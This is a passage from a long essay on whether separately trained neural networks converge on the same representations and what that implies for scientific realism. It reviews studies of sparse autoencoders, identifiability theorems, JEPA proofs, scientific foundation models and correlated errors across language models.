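The function σ removes negative values and, in some versions, small ones. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to bring ĥ close to h. To keep z sparse, researchers either add a penalty for using many entries or keep only the k largest, a method known as TopK. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, and its column in W₂ is the direction that represents it. Researchers can then look at the texts that activate an entry and try to identify what they have in common.

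Unlike distances, sparsity can single out some axes over others, but they are not always the ones we would call natural. In the table of four items, network A uses two non-zero numbers for every item, while network B uses only one. A method that looks for sparse descriptions would therefore choose B's strange axes over "animal" and "flies". Since the entries of z cannot be negative, it might instead use four features, one for each item.

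Similar problems are known to occur in practice with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) lists several, including features that split into narrower features and general features that are absorbed into specific ones. For example, a feature for words starting with L may not activate on "lion" because the autoencoder has a separate feature for lions.

Several groups have used such tools to look for features that models share. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did so for vision models of different designs. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single list of features for four language models from different developers, each with about a billion weights. Each model had its own maps into and out of the list. The shared list explained 96.6 per cent as much variance as separate autoencoders did. The activity of each entry was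 also correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as the activity of the best-matched features from separately trained autoencoders.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports that when two models process the same text, their sets of 32 most active features overlap by about 0.6 (shared features divided by all features in either set), which means about 24 of the 32 are the same. The overlap was just as high for a model that the autoencoder was not trained on. In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), shared features identified matching items across models far more reliably than the baselines did, while features private to one model performed at about chance level.

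These results show that one list of features can describe several models well. They don't show that each model would have produced that list by itself, because the training rewards sharing. Ognev and colleagues claim only that such a list can be learned. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a bias towards shared features in the standard tool for comparing two models. Training the autoencoders separately and matching their features afterwards would guard against this, but that approach has a more basic problem.

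### One network, many lists

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, Pythia-160M, with the same text in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, differed. They then paired the 32,768 features of one autoencoder with those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by incoming weights and matching by outgoing weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared, and 30 per cent were shared for a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B.

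Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another run was a vague feature for characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model really uses.

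This also limits what we can learn by comparing networks. If two autoencoders trained on the same network share only 42 per cent of their features, then finding that two networks share 40 per cent of theirs would tell us almost nothing about how different they are.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed answer so far in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature of one run reappeared in the others. About 52 per cent reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in hardly any. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments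 of words.

Their figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but they come from a different model and layer, and features were matched only by their outgoing weights. More training reduced the unstable share to about 8 per cent, where it levelled off. With a penalty in place of TopK, 81 per cent of features were stable, as Paulo and Belrose would have expected, but the autoencoder explained only 83 per cent of the variation in the vectors, compared with 89 per cent with TopK.

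Individual unstable features rarely came back, but together they covered much the same region of the space in every run, so they were not simply noise. To show how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time. Features from the plane came back only about a quarter of the time, because each run divided up the plane differently. This is the rotation problem again, but in only part of the space. The researchers don't claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

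As a control, autoencoders were trained on vectors from an untrained GPT-2. They produced few stable features, so the stability depends on something the model has learned. But an automatic procedure still found plausible descriptions for many of these features, so a plausible description is poor evidence that a feature is real.

There are mathematical reasons to expect some instability. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that many lists of features can rebuild the same vectors equally well, and that singling out one requires strong assumptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that autoencoders recover the true features if these are extremely sparse. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether real autoencoders learn lists that meet such conditions.

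### The list or the space

How much this matters depends on the kind of realism. Laudan's second thesis was that the terms of successful theories refer to things that exist. If a network's features are like a theory's terms, a realist who holds this thesis needs separately trained networks to learn mostly the same features, and would hope that those features match categories that exist in the world. The evidence supports shared features only for a minority of neurons and, within a single model, for perhaps half of the features that autoencoders find.

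A structural realist can be satisfied if networks learn the same space, even if they don't learn the same features. A map can be accurate even if its grid lines don't run north, and some regions of a representation may have no natural axes. De Varda and colleagues mention, for example, that language models place the days of the week on a circle. Any two perpendicular axes describe a circle equally well, so if two autoencoders divide it into different features, neither has missed anything.

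But the space alone contains infinitely many directions. In the table of four items, "animal or vehicle" is one, and so is "sparrow or car". Someone who accepts only the space has no grounds for saying that the world is divided into animals and vehicles, which is close to Newman's complaint that we learn almost nothing from structure alone. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes one way to get from the space to a list of features, which is to assume that the representation on which networks converge is itself sparse. This is plausible for separate objects, since any photograph contains only a few of the kinds of things that exist, but much less plausible for categories at different levels, because every sparrow is also a bird, an animal and a thing that flies.

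Features that networks reproducibly learn don't necessarily match the world's categories. Commas and initial letters are conventions of writing, and the angler's hand appears because of how people photograph fish. Better evidence of a match would be a feature that tracks one property as it changes while others stay fixed. Olah and colleagues tested something like this by drawing artificial curves, varying their angle and curvature, and recording how the curve detectors responded. The studies that found larger numbers of shared neurons and features relied on correlations and similar weights instead, which can't separate properties that always occur together in the data.

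## Does theory say that learners must converge?

Correlations can show that separately trained networks share features, but not whether they had to. A proof could show this, and the relevant research is on identifiability, which is whether the data and the training objective determine a representation up to some stated class of changes, such as rotations. If they do, all networks that reach the best possible score on the objective have the same representation apart from those changes.

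### Matching each other and matching the source

*Position* (Reizinger, Balestriero et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of identifiability. Relative identifiability means that two trained networks match each other, while absolute identifiability means that a trained network matches whatever generated the data. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero et al., 2026) draws much the same distinction between consistent representations and consistently correct ones.

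In an example of the absolute kind, a program takes an object type, a colour and a position and produces a photograph. A network identifies these factors if it can recover them from the photographs alone. It can't recover a unique description, because the same colour can be written as amounts of red, green and blue or as hue, saturation and brightness. A theorem therefore has to specify which descriptions count as equivalent.

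Only absolute identifiability bears directly on realism. Relative identifiability would explain why networks agree with one another, but two networks could match perfectly and both be wrong about the source. Reizinger and colleagues point out that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is about the similarity between two learned representations, whereas most of the theorems concern absolute identifiability.

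The absolute theorems, which might seem to favour the realist, all assume a form for the process that generated the data. SimCLR, for example, is a contrastive method that learns from pairs of altered copies of an image. Roland Zimmermann and colleagues proved in 2021 that such a method recovers the true factors if these are spread evenly over a sphere and the alterations shift them equally in every direction. Cutting out a large part of a photograph, one of the most useful alterations in practice, does not shift the factors equally. Most of these proofs also assume unlimited data and perfect training. They establish what a network would recover from a world of a certain form, but not whether our world has that form, which is what the realist wants to know.

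### Equal predictions

The best-known relative result comes from Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Durk Kingma. It covers networks that predict one of a fixed set of outputs, such as the next token or the class of an image. In the version that Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, give, the network assigns a vector f(x) to each input and a vector g(y) to each possible output, and the probability of y is

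p(y | x) = exp( f(x) · g(y) ) / Σ exp( f(x) · g(y′) )

with the sum running over all outputs y′. Comparing any output with a fixed reference output y₀ removes the sum:

log [ p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x) ] = f(x) · ( g(y) − g(y₀) )

Now suppose a second network, with vectors f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities. The left side is then the same for both, so

f(x) · ( g(y) − g(y₀) ) = f′(x) · ( g′(y) − g′(y₀) )

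for every input and output. If the vectors have M entries, M suitable outputs give M equations, which together determine f(x) from f′(x). The coefficients don't depend on x, so a single matrix A converts one representation into the other: f(x) = A f′(x).

The outputs are suitable if their M differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The diversity condition requires this of the outputs, and also of the inputs so that the conversion can be reversed. A network therefore needs more possible outputs than its vectors have entries. GPT-2 easily meets this requirement, with about 50,000 tokens and vectors of roughly a thousand entries, but a classifier with ten classes and vectors of 512 entries cannot.

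An invertible matrix can still stretch the representation unevenly. Multiplying the first entry of every input's vector by ten and dividing the first entry of every output vector by ten leaves the predictions unchanged but can change which inputs are nearest to each other. So the theorem guarantees that a simple map can join the two networks, as in model stitching, but not that they score highly on mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN).

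The result also doesn't cover a vision model and a language model, which have no outputs in common. And it would hold equally well for two networks trained on horoscopes, since the proof doesn't depend on where the probabilities come from. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that Huh and colleagues found similarity across so many training objectives because these were all versions of one objective, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for assigning high probability to the right answer. If so, some of the agreement comes from nearly all designers choosing the same objective.

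### Nearly equal predictions

No two real networks give exactly the same probabilities, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that the result does not hold in general when the probabilities differ slightly. Two networks can make predictions that are arbitrarily close and still have representations that no linear map can align.

Their construction rearranges the classes. Suppose two classifiers use vectors with two entries. The first places the output vectors for cat, dog, car and bus to the east, north, west and south of the origin. The second puts the car in the north and the dog in the west. All the output vectors have length 10, and the vector for each picture has length 1 and points towards the right class. For a picture of a cat, both classifiers give "cat" a probability of

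e¹⁰ / ( e¹⁰ + 2 + e⁻¹⁰ ) ≈ 0.9999

The two networks' outputs differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.0001 of probability among the wrong answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, is about 0.0005, and doubling the length of the output vectors reduces it to about 0.00000004. Yet the first network places cats opposite cars, while the second places cats opposite dogs. Linear maps send opposite points to opposite points, so no linear map can turn the first arrangement into the second.

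Similarly, Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers on the CIFAR-10 photographs and found some that performed about equally well but had substantially different representations, apparently for the same reason. The problem is worst when a network is almost certain of every answer, because the arrangement of the classes then affects only tiny probabilities. Language models are usually less certain of the next word, so their predictions probably constrain their representations more, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

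Nielsen and colleagues also defined a stricter distance between predictions, based on how the logarithms of the probabilities vary, and proved that networks close by this distance do have similar representations. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations. This somewhat supports Huh and colleagues' idea that greater capacity leads to convergence, but the theorem does not explain why wider networks should be closer.

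Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, asks the same question about abstract world models. A transducer has hidden states, receives actions and produces outputs. One example alternates between 0 and 1 as long as the action is "continue" and freezes for a step when the action is "stay". It needs only two hidden states, but a redundant version might use four, which could be merged in pairs to recover the simpler one. Cifuentes proved that, for two restricted types of transducer, if two transducers behave almost identically, their simplest versions have nearly the same structure. For transducers in general, even identical behaviour does not guarantee a common structure.

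A transducer specifies what would follow from every sequence of actions, which is the kind of structure ontic structural realists care about. But the result matters for networks only if they contain such world models. Other researchers have found signs of one of the two restricted types inside language models, and Cifuentes knows of no experiment that has found the other.

### How close real networks come

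For networks, the theorems about equal and nearly equal predictions concern only the last vector before the output. Nelson and colleagues extended the theory to earlier layers. Suppose training fixes the network's outputs, and suppose that the layers between the representation and the output never stretch or shrink a small distance by more than a factor of 1 + L. The representations of two perfectly trained copies then match, after a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

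ε = c · √( 2L + L² )

where c does not depend on the network's weights. If L is 0.01, the square root is 0.14. If the later layers can double a distance, so that L is 1, it is 1.73, about twelve times as large. The guarantee is therefore useful only for networks whose later layers are very gentle. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, changes that tightened the limit on stretching did make separately trained copies more alike.

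Nelson's team then measured pairs of existing networks with the same design and training data. They found the best map from one network to the other and expressed the average remaining error as a share of the representation's diameter. The error was 0.150 with the best rigid map and 0.131 with the best linear map for two copies of the language model Pythia-160M, and 0.206 and 0.175 for two copies of the image classifier ResNet-18. Nelson and colleagues call the linear fit between language models excellent. That seems generous, because most pairs of vectors are much closer together than the two furthest apart, so an error of 13 per cent of the diameter could still change many vectors' neighbours.

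They also tried to remove the arbitrary rotation without comparing the networks. Independent component analysis (ICA) rotates a set of vectors until its entries are as statistically independent as possible. If two networks share the same independent factors, applying ICA to each should give them the same axes, apart from order and sign. For the Pythia pair, ICA closed 25 per cent of the gap between reordering the entries and finding the best rigid map, and for the ResNet pair it closed 40 per cent. So there may be preferred axes, but ICA finds them only partly.

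### From agreement to the source

Nelson and colleagues need further assumptions to get from consistent representations to correct ones. The network must reconstruct its inputs perfectly, and the true factors must be independent and not normally distributed. The mapping from factors to data must also involve little local stretching. A white square moving across a black picture meets this last condition, because moving it slightly to the right changes a thin strip of pixels on each side, and the strips are the same size wherever the square starts. If the square can also grow, the same small movement changes more pixels when the square is large, so the condition holds only roughly.

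On four sets of images with known factors, ICA improved an ordinary autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input. A score for whether each learned entry captured only one factor rose from 0.39 to 0.65, above the best specialised network's 0.59. So learners can recover the factors behind data when experimenters built those factors in. ICA also made genetic changes slightly easier to detect in microscope images of cells from batches that the classifier had never seen. Nobody has a complete list of the true factors behind those images, or behind the photographs and text on which networks are said to converge.

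Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, note that researchers still don't agree on what representations are converging towards. They propose a list of attributes, Z, with a 1 for each attribute an object has and a 0 for each it lacks. A network's vector for the object is then

f = A( Z ⊙ M ) + η

Here M is the list of weights the network gives the attributes, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, A turns each attribute into a direction, and η is error. Every network has the same Z, but A, M and η differ. Two objects that share enough attributes are close in any good network, provided that each object has few attributes, the directions are nearly perpendicular and the errors are small. The other distances can still differ, because networks weight the attributes differently. The corrected measurements show roughly this pattern.

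The model also implies that networks should agree more on things they have seen more often. Bangachev and colleagues tested this on English words and found that language models and text-embedding models were more similar on common ones, with the error shrinking roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the word's frequency, as sampling error does. But they assume that Z belongs to the object. "Often kept as a pet" would serve as an attribute as well as "mammal" would, so a shared list of attributes could reflect human interests as easily as natural kinds.

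### A theorem about training pairs

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis needs a result for networks that share neither inputs nor outputs. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) offers one for joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. A JEPA learns from positive pairs, which are inputs that its designers treat as belonging together, such as two captions of one photograph. The network gives each input a vector, and training brings the two vectors in a pair closer together. A second part of the objective keeps the vectors as a whole spread out, because otherwise the network could give every input the same vector.

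As in Huh and colleagues' proof from co-occurrence, the idealised world has a finite number of states, and each modality turns every state into its own distinct observation. Suppose that the positive pairs for images and those for text join the same states equally often, and that the training problem has only one best solution, up to rotation. Then

f_image( image of z ) = Q · f_text( text of z )

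for every state z, where Q is a single rotation (possibly with a reflection). The proof takes only a few lines. Since each observation stands for one state, both training problems can be rewritten as problems about states, and they turn out to be the same problem. Everything therefore depends on whether its solution is unique.

A world with three equally common scenes, a beach, a harbour and a street, shows how uniqueness can come about. Let the encoder give each scene a single number. To keep the numbers spread out, require them to average 0 and their squares to average 1. Suppose one positive pair in ten joins the beach with the harbour, and both members of every other pair show the same scene. The cost is the average squared difference within a pair, so the encoder can bring it to zero only by giving the beach and the harbour the same number. The solution is

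beach 0.71, harbour 0.71, street −1.41

or the same with the signs reversed, which is all that a rotation can do to a single number. An image encoder and a text encoder trained separately would both have to find it.

For longer vectors, we can rank the possible patterns over the states by how well positive pairs preserve them. A network whose vectors have k entries learns the k best-preserved patterns. Its solution is unique up to rotation if there is a spectral gap, meaning that positive pairs preserve the k-th pattern strictly better than the next.

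If the two modalities have different pairs, a second theorem limits how far apart the encoders can be. The limit grows with the mismatch between the pairs and shrinks as the gap widens. If the text pairs join the harbour with the street instead, the text encoder gives the three scenes −1.41, 0.71 and 0.71. With the sign chosen to bring the encoders closer, their average squared difference is 1, on a scale where perfect agreement gives 0 and unrelated encoders give 2.

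Real observations also carry details of their own, such as a caption's wording or a photograph's camera angle. Two people's captions describe the same scene in different words, while two altered copies of one caption also share wording. Balestriero and LeCun prove that pairing altered copies can make a network use part of its vector for wording, which no image could match. They argue less formally that predicting the next token has the same drawback, because it pairs the start of a document with a continuation that has the same author and style.

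### A small text model against a large one

To test this, Balestriero and LeCun trained text encoders of the same size on captions of 29,000 photographs, five per photograph, and compared them with a separately trained image encoder. With ten neighbours, mKNN was 0.062 for training on pairs of different captions of the same photograph, 0.047 for training on pairs of altered copies of the same caption, and 0.042 for next-token prediction. Chance was 0.01. Giving the next-token model two captions of the same photograph in a row raised its score only to 0.043, so the extra information was not enough by itself to produce the higher score.

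They then trained an encoder with 109 million weights on texts attached to 940 million web images. On the Wikipedia test that Huh and colleagues used, it scored 0.184 with the vision model DINOv2. Qwen2.5-72B, the best of the language models they tried, has 72 billion weights and scored 0.154. A network the size of the encoder, trained on the same texts to predict the next token, scored 0.111. The encoder also led on 5,000 captioned photographs, scoring 0.161 to Qwen2.5-72B's 0.108.

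Two problems make this advantage less certain. A fourth training run, with one setting changed, reached only 0.121, which brings the average of the four to 0.168. Also, although the encoder was never given an image, two of the three texts for each picture came from an image-captioning program that processes images with CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. In a smaller experiment, Balestriero and LeCun replaced the program's captions with paraphrases by a model given only the web page's own description of the image, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060.

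If the two models differed only by a rotation, as the theorem requires, they would score 1, far above even 0.184.

### When both members of a pair show the same scene

Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, accepts the algebra but doubts that its conditions can hold. Balestriero and LeCun introduce good pairs as two observations of one scene, which in their idealised world would mean that both members of every pair come from the same state. The beach is then never paired with the harbour, and every possible choice of numbers gives a loss of zero.

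Li's smallest example has three states and one number for each. With the three scenes, an image encoder and a text encoder could settle on these values:

| | Beach | Harbour | Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Text encoder | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 |

Both sets average 0, their squares average 1, and both have zero loss. But the image encoder puts the beach and the harbour as far apart as it can, while the text encoder doesn't distinguish them. The average squared difference is 2 whether or not we reverse the signs, so two perfectly trained encoders can be unrelated. With 60 states and vectors of eight entries, the equally good solutions form a space of 436 dimensions, only 28 of which come from rotations.

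The theorem is still true in this case, but it implies nothing because its uniqueness condition fails, unless the vector is long enough to capture every difference between the states. Balestriero and LeCun's formal statement allows pairs to join different states, and they describe good pairs as coming from states "that the world itself relates". On that reading the theorem does imply something, as the pairs of beach and harbour showed. But then somebody has to specify which states are related, and Li notes that the experiments do not establish the uniqueness condition either way.

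The experimental results still hold, and Li accepts them as evidence that the choice of pairs affects similarity. Real captions leave out details, so they never satisfied the assumption that each observation determines the state. Balestriero and LeCun themselves acknowledge that no experiment meets the theorem's conditions exactly.

Li also proves that missing information can make the solution unique again, although Huh and colleagues regarded lost information as the main obstacle to convergence. For example, if "boats by the water" describes some beaches and some harbours, it can be paired with captions of either. This links the two scenes indirectly, even if both captions in each pair describe the same scene. However, captions and photographs lose different information, so the unique solution for text need not match the one for images.

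The networks themselves may also narrow the choice. Unlike the idealised encoder, a real one can't easily give two similar photographs opposite numbers. Balestriero and LeCun say that training on limited data relies on such biases. If these biases produce most of the agreement, shared design explains it better than the theorem does.

### Where the pairs come from

If positive pairs join the beach with the harbour, image and text encoders both learn to separate the seaside from the street. If the pairs instead join the harbour with the street, both learn to separate built-up places from the beach. In either case the encoders agree perfectly because they were trained on the same pairs, so their agreement can't show which grouping is right, or whether either is.

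Designers choose many of these pairs. Balestriero and LeCun's image encoder learned from altered views of a photograph, with colours shifted and one view in five turned grey, so training favoured representations that depended less on colour. Reizinger and colleagues cite a proof that a network's recovery of factors is guaranteed only for those that such alterations leave unchanged. Two networks trained this way might both represent ripe and unripe tomatoes as similar because their designers had decided that colour should matter less.

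Video is a better candidate for pairs that the world supplies. Somebody chose what to film, but physics largely determines the order of events within a clip. Balestriero and LeCun trained encoders on 7,000 clips with 20 captions each. When the text encoder learned from different captions of a clip, mKNN rose from 0.059 to 0.067 if the image pairs were different frames instead of crops of one frame. The gain was small but appeared in every run.

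DINOv2 showed the opposite pattern. It was more similar to the image encoder trained on crops (0.144) than to the one trained on frames (0.132), presumably because DINOv2 had also been trained on crops. The theory predicts this result, but it complicates using similarity to DINOv2 as a measure of closeness to reality, because part of the score reflects whether the designers of the two models chose the same kind of pair.

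A realist can reply that choosing a rule for making pairs does not settle which pairs the rule produces. Suppose the rule is to pair whatever an unattended harbour camera records within the same second. An engineer chose the second, and choosing a day would have paired morning events with evening ones. But given the rule, the harbour determines how often boats are paired with water. The pairs then express a definite relation, nearness between events. Newman said that a claim about structure needs a definite relation, and he thought Russell could use this one.

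If learners converged under one such rule, that would be evidence that they had found the structure of that relation. We could show that dogs and wolves are alike in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of relation only if encoders trained on pairs from very different rules, such as nearness in time, nearness in space and descent from a common ancestor, arrived at much the same arrangement. The difference between crops and frames is an early sign that the rule matters, but these two rules are too similar to show how much.

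## Does agreement hold across different data, and does it track truth?

Data from scientific instruments and physics simulations depend less on people's choices than photographs and web text do, so models trained on the scientific data come closer to the independence of Perrin's routes. Scientists have also measured or calculated many of the properties these models ought to represent, so the models' representations can be checked against those values, which is rarely possible with captioned photographs.

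### Molecules, materials and proteins

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*. Some models take a molecule as a string of characters, some take the positions of its atoms, and others take the sequence or structure of a protein. The researchers mostly measured similarity with Huh and colleagues' version of centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is restricted to nearest neighbours.

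The most similar string and position models were more alike than any language and vision models in the original tests. A string leaves out a molecule's shape, but the small molecules in this comparison were close to their lowest-energy shapes, which the pattern of atoms and bonds largely determines. Each format therefore lost little of the information in the other, which is nearly what Huh and colleagues' proof assumes. Protein sequence models and protein structure models were almost twice as similar as the string and position models.

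On OMat24, a large materials dataset, the more accurately a model predicted energies, the more its representations resembled those of the most accurate model. Edamadaka and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are learning "a common underlying representation of physical reality".

The models still have a lot in common, however. Many of them learned from OMat24 itself, and on familiar inputs the training data affected similarity more than the design did. For example, an eSEN model trained on OMat24 was more like a different design trained on OMat24 than like another eSEN trained on other data. Most of the position models also learned to reproduce energies calculated with density functional theory, an approximate way of working out how electrons behave, and nearly all of those calculations used the same family of approximations. If the approximation is wrong about some kind of bond,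 every model that reproduces the error will score as accurate, and they will all agree. The string models provide better evidence here because they never learned from those energies.

The model MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representations had little in common with those of the other good models. The researchers think it overfitted to a narrow range of chemistry, since one of the others does much better on a broader test. But MACE-OFF was also trained on a different dataset, with energies computed using a different approximation, so we would expect it to differ from the others if similarity depends on training data.

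The most awkward result for a realist came from unfamiliar inputs. The researchers gave the materials models large molecules unlike anything most of them had trained on. They measured how much information two models shared by taking each input's nearest neighbour in one model and checking where it ranked among that input's neighbours in the other. On familiar materials, the weaker models differed from one another in many ways. On the unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models did badly but carried almost the same information, and they now grouped by architecture instead of by training data.

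The overall layouts of the models' representations agreed most where the models were least accurate. Similarity between close neighbours fell on the unfamiliar molecules, so the result depends on the measure. But someone who looked only at the overall layout could easily conclude that the models understood large molecules best.

### Galaxies through different instruments

Astronomy separates the world more cleanly from the people who describe it, because no one can arrange a galaxy before photographing it. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) ran 11 families of models, without retraining them, on optical images from the ground, infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope, and spectra, which record how much light a galaxy gives off at each wavelength. They fitted a linear predictor to each model's representation of the images to estimate a galaxy's redshift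 (a guide to its distance), the mass of its stars, and its rate of star formation relative to its mass.

Larger models recovered more of this physics. Within a family, the models that recovered more also had more similar neighbours, with rank correlations of about 0.7 between the physics score and mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN). CKA showed no such trend. The pattern also held between images and spectra, though no network had processed both kinds of data. Deleting the directions that encode the three quantities lowered similarity in all 21 pairs of image models, while deleting random directions did not lower it.

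This is some of the best evidence that agreement and accuracy can rise together. But only two of the 11 families were trained mainly on astronomical data, and the rest on everyday photographs, video and text. Training on the same galaxy images therefore can't explain much of the agreement, but a shared way of processing photographs might. In the comparisons between telescopes, the same network, with the same weights, processed both images. Only the comparison with spectra used two separately trained networks, and there similarity rose much more slowly with the physics score.

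The exception was DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. Its larger versions recovered the physics as well as smaller ones or better, but became less similar to the other families. DINOv3's mKNN rose with size in only 9 of 27 comparisons, against 51 of 69 for all the other models. Borrell and colleagues left DINOv3 out of most of their later tests because its smaller models had learned to imitate one large one. However, this exclusion makes the remaining correlations look more consistent than the full set of models would justify.

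The models also agreed on a pattern that comes from the telescopes. Their directions for mass and redshift overlapped, as if more distant galaxies were heavier. This is mainly because telescopes can detect very distant galaxies only if they are bright, and bright galaxies tend to be massive. The catalogue therefore shows a link between mass and distance that does not hold for galaxies in general.

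*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examined every layer of 36 models and found shared neighbourhoods above chance in all 139 comparisons between instruments. The researchers then fitted a redshift predictor to a model's representation of one telescope's images and applied it unchanged to the same model's representation of the other's. They scored it by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. R² averaged 0.50 within one telescope's images, but across telescopes it was negative every time, meaning the predictions were worse than guessing the average, with a median of −1.43.

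This failure is less damaging than it sounds, because the test is very strict. Even a rotation that left the kernel unchanged could make the predictor fail. The failure shows that the networks share relations among galaxies without sharing a coordinate system, which a structural realist could accept.

Other findings in the study fit realism less well. The neighbourhoods stayed largely the same after Duraphe and colleagues removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift, so it is unclear which physical properties the agreement reflects. Larger models were also no more similar to each other than smaller ones were, after the researchers controlled for width and type of design.

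### Predicting the results of actions

In engineering, a world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change when an agent acts. This makes world models closer than image classifiers to what ontic structural realists care about.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained world models on five simulated tasks, such as navigating a maze, pushing an object and moving a rope. Each model had a fixed image network and a predictor that used the network's vectors and a proposed action to predict the vectors for the next moment. The researchers varied only the image network from model to model. They then used mKNN to compare each predictor's inner layers with those of a reference predictor, one of the best at planning.

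After one pass through the training data, the predictors were mostly less alike than the image networks. By the tenth pass, the predictors built on transformers had usually become more alike again. Learning what actions do therefore seems to have produced some agreement beyond what the predictors inherited from the image networks, although this agreement did not keep growing with longer training.

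The predictor built on a ResNet, a convolutional design, was dissimilar to the others on every task. It was generally the worst planner, so its dissimilarity could reflect weakness, as with other weak models. In the maze, however, design explains the similarity better than competence does. The ResNet predictor reached the goal there 76 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the predictors built on the three larger versions of DINOv2 (72 to 74 per cent), which were the most similar to the reference.

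Li and colleagues also joined the first half of one predictor to the second half of another, using small trained networks as adapters. One hybrid combined the first half of a DINOv2-based predictor with the second half of one based on SigLIP, an image network trained with captions. It solved the maze 90 per cent of the time and a harder task with a wall 62 per cent of the time. Hybrids whose first half came from a third image network, MAE, almost never got past the wall, although the intact MAE model got past it more than half the time.

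All these predictors shared the same training data, design and human-programmed simulator. The experiment removed only one common cause, the image network, and this alone revealed a gap between transformers and the convolutional design. A stronger test would vary the predictor's design and train the models on separate data from the same world.

### Shared mistakes

If agreement tracks truth, networks should agree more when they are right. But *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that representations in language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights were most similar on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. However, it measured similarity with CKA, which gave untrained networks a higher score (0.86) than trained ones (0.61), so much of the score may reflect shared design.

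Answers are easier to check than representations. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected the answers of hundreds of language models to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where two models were both wrong. The restriction to errors matters because two good models will agree on most questions by being right.

| Set of questions | Models | Same wrong answer, when both err | Expected from random guessing |
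|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even from different companies. According to the researchers' regression for Helm, when two average models from different companies both err, they give the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. The figure is about 74 per cent if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

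Some of this agreement has an innocent explanation. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and a good model may choose the one that is nearly right. As models improve, tricky questions also make up more of the ones they still miss. Kim and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns against interpreting raw agreement without accounting for how attractive each question's wrong options are. Sometimes models agree on an answer marked wrong because it is correct and the answer key is mistaken.

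Whatever the cause, shared errors change what agreement is worth. Suppose that several models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and evenly spread over the wrong options, and three models give the same answer, that answer is right with probability

0.8³ / ( 0.8³ + 3 × 0.067³ ) ≈ 0.998

Now suppose that one question in ten contains a trap that leads every model to the same wrong answer. On the other nine the models err independently and are right 89 per cent of the time, so each is still right on 80 per cent overall. If three models agree, the answer is right with probability

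0.9 × 0.89³ / ( 0.9 × 0.89³ + 0.1 ) ≈ 0.86

(The chance that three models agree on a wrong answer without a trap is too small to matter.)

| | Three models agree | Ten models agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 99.8% | over 99.99% |
| A shared trap in one question in ten | 86% | 73% |

If some questions are traps that lead every model to the same wrong answer, unanimity among ten models is weaker evidence that an answer is true than unanimity among three, or than a single model's answer. The ten always agree on a trap question, but on an ordinary question at least one of them usually makes a mistake, so unanimity makes it more likely that the question is a trap.

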